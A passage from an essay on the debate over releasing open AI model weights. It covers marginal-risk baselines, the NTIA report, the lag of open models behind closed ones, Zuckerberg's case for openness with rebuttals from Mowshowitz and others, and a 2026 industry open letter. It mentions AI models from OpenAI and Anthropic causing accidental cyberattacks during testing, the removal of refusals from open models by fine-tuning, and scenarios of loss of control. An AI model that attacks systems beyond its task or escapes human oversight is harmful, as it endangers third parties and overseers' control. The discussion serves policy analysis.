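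Both answers can be correct, but together they can mislead. Suppose five developers each have a similar model ready. The first release adds a risk of 0.5 per cent, and each later one adds 0.05 per cent, because attackers gain little from a second model of the same kind. If all five publish, the total risk is 0.7 per cent. Each developer, expecting the other four to publish, can truthfully report that its own release adds 0.05 per cent. The five reports add up to 0.25 per cent. They leave out the other 0.45 per cent, which is the extra risk from making the first such model public, because each developer attributes it to the others.

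The expectation that others will publish can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of the five developers thinks the benefits of publishing justify adding a risk of up to 0.2 per cent. If a developer expects the other four to withhold, its own release would add 0.5 percentage points, so it withholds. If it expects them to publish, its release would add only 0.05 points, so it publishes. Either outcome is stable once everyone expects it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. Mowshowitz made the same comparison in 2026 when discussing a proposed slowdown of the whole industry.

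The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. A company that cannot influence its rivals should use the small figure, provided it is honest about how likely they are to publish. A government able to stop all five should use the large one. A government that can stop only three should use a figure in between, which is why foreign competition matters so much to this debate.

Baselines also change over time. Thinking Machines measured its Inkling models against existing open models, and Inkling then became part of the baseline for the next developer. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass that test while the total risk rises.

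Mowshowitz accepts marginal reasoning. In 2024, defending SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the most expensive models, he stressed that the bill excluded harms people could have caused with publicly available knowledge. By this standard, a truck maker would be responsible for a truck bomb only if the bomb would not have worked in another company's truck. He thought courts were well equipped to judge such questions. But he objects to using a bad baseline as an excuse. When some opponents of regulation argued that open models add little risk because closed ones are easy to trick into misbehaving, he answered that this was a reason to worry more about the closed models.

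Nobody calculated the 99 and 99.9 per cent figures from data. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the framework, argued in 2024 that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to take very seriously, and Mowshowitz replied that rough numbers are still the clearest way to state a view. The figures are poor evidence of how dangerous Llama was, but they show clearly that Mowshowitz had two baselines in mind and which one gave the larger risk.

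### The NTIA's answer

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for a report on open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published it on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict the weights of the systems then available. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency used a marginal analysis, assessing the specific risks of open weights rather than those of AI in general.

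The NTIA's central finding was that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions on open model weights were warranted, or to show that they would never be appropriate. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risks grew. Collecting evidence would include encouraging standards and, where appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures.

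There is a good case for building the capacity to monitor risks before restricting open models. Restrictions would immediately hurt the small companies, researchers and charities that use these models, while the benefits in 2024 were speculative. Mowshowitz also thought the models then available were fine to publish. Given the uncertainty about the next model, however, he wanted a limit stated in advance, whereas the NTIA wanted the government to be able to recognise when it needed one.

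Because the release of open weights is irreversible, monitoring one model can help officials decide about the next but can't help them recall the first. The plan works if danger rises gradually, so that officials see a mildly harmful model before a very harmful one. It also needs a government that can act on what it sees, and the NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

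Mowshowitz's later views partly support the NTIA's assumption. In 2024 he warned that by the time AI shocked everyone into action, somebody might already have released the weights of a sufficiently advanced model. By 2026 he thought that, unless dangerous capabilities arrived very suddenly, smaller disasters caused by human misuse would probably come first and give people a chance to react. But he doubted that they would react seriously before something catastrophic happened or people got badly hurt. Two years after the NTIA's report, the White House was still showing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models.

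### Harm so far

Two years of collecting evidence should have shown how much of the harm done with AI comes from open models, but no figure for 2026 seems to have been published. The best-known incidents involved closed models that their developers were supposed to control. Willison's July newsletter for sponsors led with accidental cyberattacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

These incidents show that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. They are weak evidence about misuse, because nobody had set out to use the models against those targets. The clearest case of harm from open models remains the use of modified image generators to make child sexual abuse material, which Casper and colleagues described. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' earlier finding that the marginal risk from sexual images was already considerable. No case involving language models is as well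 documented.

Any count of attacks that used open models would probably be too low. After an attack, a company that runs a closed model can search its records and identify the account responsible, but the developer of an open model has no record of what someone does with it at home. A low count would therefore be only partly reassuring.

### How long the warning lasts

The strongest reason for calm is that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which gives people time to see what is coming and prepare. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, though he accepts much of the critique. He agrees that nobody can permanently prevent the misuse of an open model, or a loss of control over it, because anyone can retrain it. He adds that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open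 weights, and that the few whose proposals would rule them out treat this as a side effect.

The delay helps only if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime and finish their repairs before the open version is released. One reader of Mowshowitz's April 2024 post suggested requiring every model to spend some time on its developer's servers before publication. A reply called this better than nothing, but objected that a trial with the safeguards on would not show whether the model was safe to publish without them.

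It is uncertain how long the delay will be for hacking. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written earlier in 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in writing and running code, because developers can learn a lot from public programs. Lambert was less sure about cybersecurity, since outsiders don't know how much specialist knowledge went into Mythos. Lambert also pointed out that a modern AI product includes tools and infrastructure as well as weights, so a rival with a comparable model might still not match it.

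This is a fair objection to assuming that open models will catch up on schedule. It is weaker as a reply to Mowshowitz, because skill with code, which Lambert was confident about, is a large part of what an attacker needs, and the tools around a model are ordinary software that other people can write.

Mowshowitz forecast that open models would probably match Mythos within a year. That looks reasonable after the jump in hacking scores from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, although a test score doesn't show that a model can plan and carry out a whole attack unaided. Of the responses he considered possible, only repairing enough software in time depends on how long open models take to catch up. He expected the same race to begin again with the next dangerous capability.

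## Does openness protect against misuse and help the United States?

Defenders have to win that race, and Mark Zuckerberg argued that open weights will help them in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", the letter Meta published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended the letter as covering all the main arguments for openness, and Mowshowitz replied to it point by point. Zuckerberg returned to the subject in two essays in summer 2026, where he answered some of the objections.

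### Many eyes

Zuckerberg divides the harm AI might do into intentional and unintentional harm. He argues that open models are less likely to cause unintentional harm because they are more transparent and many people can examine them. He cites Linux, the free operating system, as a precedent and expects AI to develop in the same way.

Mowshowitz agrees that outside scrutiny is an advantage, but points out that Linux users all want roughly the same thing. A flaw in Linux mostly hurts the person running the system, who wants it fixed and can usually fix it and try again. A secure operating system protects its user from other people. A safe AI model also has to protect other people from its user, and a user planning a phishing campaign has no reason to install a safer version.

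That answer succeeds for deliberate misuse. Zuckerberg's claim is stronger for honest mistakes, since a hospital that runs an open model wants to know about the model's errors and will gladly replace it. Scrutiny also produces safety research. Palisade, for example, could measure how cheaply Llama's refusals can be removed because it had the weights. But scrutiny can't stop people who prefer the flawed version from using it. Researchers could get part of the benefit from supervised access to a closed model's weights, although the developer would then choose who gets access.

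### Arming the defenders

Zuckerberg argues that wide deployment of AI will protect against small groups of bad actors. Meta protects its social networks by running AI at scale, and he expects other large institutions to keep misuse in check the same way. He had similarly argued to Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, the April 2024 podcast interview, that someone with a weaker AI will have less success hacking a system that a stronger AI protects.

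Mowshowitz answers that Meta wins these contests because its tools are better than its attackers'. Publishing the best model gives both sides the same one. Zuckerberg's remark to Patel has this problem too, because it assumes that the defender has the stronger AI.

Zuckerberg gave a better answer in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He argues that defenders will have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same model, and that they will sometimes have more advanced models too. He concedes Mowshowitz's point with the second claim, since defenders can have a better model only if somebody keeps it from the attackers. The first claim depends on whether computing power decides such contests, a question Mowshowitz raised in 2024.

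Openness might protect against misuse in software. A large company can search its own code more thoroughly than a criminal gang can, and a repair is easy to distribute once someone has written it. Zuckerberg adds that wide access helps secure the many small systems that nobody else would check. He cites Hugging Face, which he says relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after the OpenAI model's attack.

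Biology looks much worse for defenders. When Patel asked about bioweapons, Zuckerberg admitted that he did not know whether everything worked like software security. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. Zuckerberg's August essay proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments. It also says that Meta and others should adjust if harmful examples start to appear, but adjustments would not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

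### Stealing what is closed

Zuckerberg treats governments separately because they have the resources to steal closed models. He argues that China is very good at espionage, so closing American models would delay China's access only briefly, and that America does better to rely on its openness.

Mowshowitz agreed that security at the leading labs was "woefully inadequate" and concluded that they should improve it. He thought the claim that nobody can keep a secret was plainly false. He quoted Arthur Breitman, among others, who pointed out that China had failed to copy several important military technologies, such as the design of nuclear submarine propellers.

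Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who thought that releasing Llama 3.1 405B was beneficial, also rejected this part of the letter. Heim argued that a thief keeps stolen technology hidden to exploit it, whereas publication gives it to the whole world, including attackers who are not governments. Weights are also easier to protect than code or research ideas, because they run to hundreds of gigabytes and a company has a better chance of preventing or noticing their removal. Heim did not think protecting them would be easy, but wanted companies to make theft harder rather than give up.

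Mowshowitz added that Zuckerberg's premise, if true, would be a reason for alarm, because a lab that can't keep any model from its enemies has to decide before creating a model whether it is too dangerous.

This is the weakest of the letter's arguments. Even if theft were certain, that would justify publishing a model only if one more government having it were about as bad as everybody having it. Zuckerberg himself undercut the argument in August 2026. While opposing rules that might slow American releases, he wrote that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". If so, good security is valuable even if it only delays theft.

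Distillation supports his conclusion better than theft does. Amodei says industrial-scale distillation of American models can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the American frontier. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation requires only the model's answers.

### Open models or none

The letter also presents a choice between a world with open models and a world without them. Mowshowitz, who wants to limit open models rather than ban them, called the world without them "a fever dream". He added that part of the dispute is whether open models should follow ordinary safety rules.

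Mowshowitz is right that this was a false choice, but it becomes more real near the frontier. Zuckerberg wanted open models to become the industry standard and match the best closed ones. If closed models keep improving and nobody can make a very capable open model safe, a fixed limit on capability will eventually prevent open models from keeping up. Broad restrictions had also become a real possibility by 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. However, Mowshowitz wants restrictions based on a model's capability rather than its country of origin.

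### What the letter left out

Mowshowitz objected more strongly to what Zuckerberg left out of his letter. Zuckerberg did not mention catastrophic risk, even to dismiss it. He treated AI as a tool throughout, although he was predicting billions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf.

One missing danger is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own ends and people can no longer stop them. Another comes from competition and requires neither malice nor a malfunction. Suppose a company makes an employee approve everything its agents do. A rival drops the rule, works faster and takes its customers, so the first company drops it too. After enough rounds, AI systems make most of the decisions, although nobody planned it. This outcome fits neither of Zuckerberg's categories well. Closed models create the same pressure, but a government could order a handful of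 companies to keep people involved. Mowshowitz argues that with open models, the government would have to monitor every computer.

Zuckerberg had been more willing to talk about limits in April. He told Patel that nobody should be dogmatic about openness, that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold a model back if some qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. Asked for an example, he said the important question was which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel replied that anyone could remove the mitigation by fine-tuning. "That's true," said Zuckerberg, who then said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than anyone else's. He had at least set a condition for release, but his test fails where it matters most, because Meta can't enforce its mitigations on other people's machines.

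The July 2024 letter dropped the condition, but the condition later returned. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence might require Meta to be careful about what it published, as *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta would publish some models again, and that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. Meta now has a procedure for setting the kind of limit Mowshowitz had asked for, but Zuckerberg does not say in his essay where that limit should be.

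Zuckerberg's 2026 essays also address part of what the letter left out. In the first, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, he treated access to superintelligence as the "defining question" and based safety on a balance of power. Mowshowitz dismissed it as an essay about "cool smart glasses" that never considered real superintelligence. That criticism does not fit the much longer August essay, in which Zuckerberg discusses loss of control directly. He proposes having many agents with different owners check one another and devoting most computing power to goals set by people.

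This treats competition as the safeguard, whereas Mowshowitz considers it part of the danger. Zuckerberg himself describes this pressure when he says that any lab that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. He also argues that if billions of people come to trust personal agents, then by definition developers will have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. This doesn't follow, because people can trust a product that doesn't deserve it.

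A balance of power also requires wide access more than it requires open weights. Meta plans to offer free versions of its agents to billions of people, and it can do that from its own servers. Open weights do add valuable protection against being cut off. In 2026, for example, customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 temporarily lost access when the US government used export controls to shut the model down.

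### Did Llama help China?

Mowshowitz expected the largest effect of Llama 3.1 to be helping America's rivals. He called the argument that publishing the model would strengthen America against China "essentially gaslighting", and pointed out that nobody maintains Linux to give America the lead in operating systems. Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would become the standard that others built on.

Zuckerberg's prediction failed. By July 2026 China dominated open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That month, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects ranked the leading developers by their best models and put Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Moonshot third with Kimi K3, and Meta sixth with a closed model.

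Mowshowitz's prediction is harder to judge. Chinese companies did catch up, but that doesn't show that Llama was the reason. One direct link is that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Llama models on R1's answers and published them as small versions of R1. In this case, Llama helped DeepSeek spread its work after DeepSeek had already built the stronger model.

Lambert explains Kimi K3's strength without mentioning Llama. Moonshot reported that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, and one of those changes built on academic work from late 2024. Chinese labs have also had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their computing power for training, and catching up takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese engineers may well have learned a lot from Llama's weights and Meta's long 2024 technical paper, though how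 much is a guess. China also leads in open models partly because the strongest American companies keep their best models closed.

This lead has produced a new argument for American releases, that people will use open models anyway and should have a good American one. Zuckerberg makes it in the August essay, where he also opposes restrictions on foreign models and asks for looser rules on training data and distillation. Platformer observed that his proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, on the same day as the essay.

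The argument is sound for an American model that only matches the best Chinese one. Releasing such a model gives China little it doesn't already have, so Mowshowitz's 2024 objection hardly applies. But Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world, and once they pull ahead, each release gives rivals part of the lead he values so highly.

### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a group of companies published an open letter to American policymakers. Tom's Hardware counted 25 companies and noted that reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models had appeared four days earlier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both mostly offer closed models.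 Anthropic did not sign. The final text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The signers argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models cheaply, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they mostly repeat the arguments that openness lets more people find flaws and gives defenders strong tools, and add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared training resources, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

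Mowshowitz replied that the signers mainly wanted to make other companies' products cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so customers who pay less for models have more to spend on chips. He repeated a joke by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, who said he looked forward to Nvidia publishing the code for its chip software and Microsoft publishing the code for Windows.

That explains Nvidia's enthusiasm better than it explains the full list of signers. Free models take sales from OpenAI and Google, and Mowshowitz treats their signatures as gestures that required no sacrifice. The charge is hard to disprove because he counts signatures against the letter both when they serve the signer's interests and when they require no sacrifice. The signers also include Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to sign. Everyone's motives are a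 good reason to check their claims, but they don't determine whether the claims are true.

In Anthropic's response, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, whether or not anyone publishes the weights, so he wants to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepted much of the letter's economic case but saw no reason to assume that openness makes safeguards easier to develop or favours defenders.

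Mowshowitz found this entirely reasonable, but he says nothing can make open models safer, while Amodei thinks new training methods may. Amodei does not say what should happen when a capable open model fails its tests. If the developer cannot fix it, the only effective remedy is to keep the weights private, so mandatory testing could become the limit on open models that Mowshowitz wants. Amodei concedes that testing would need to cover China too.

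Lambert, whose publication Interconnects signed the letter, had made a better case for it a few days earlier. He thinks publishing even Claude Mythos would have done relatively minor harm. He expects open models to pass every capability threshold eventually, regardless of the law, and fears that heavy regulation would lead people to think they no longer had to prepare. He also argues that restricting open models in America would leave its defenders with closed models that limit security work, while attackers abroad used capable Chinese ones. In his view, cheap open models also reduce the leading labs' profits, which slows their investment in more powerful systems and gives society more time.

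The point about defenders is strong in the short term, and the point about profits should appeal to anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast. Lambert also agrees with Mowshowitz on more points than the letter suggests. He calls it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and says that openly releasing a model as far ahead of its rivals as Mythos was in April would pose serious risks. He wants governments to get much better at evaluating models, but he does not say how they should stop a developer who is about to release such a model openly.
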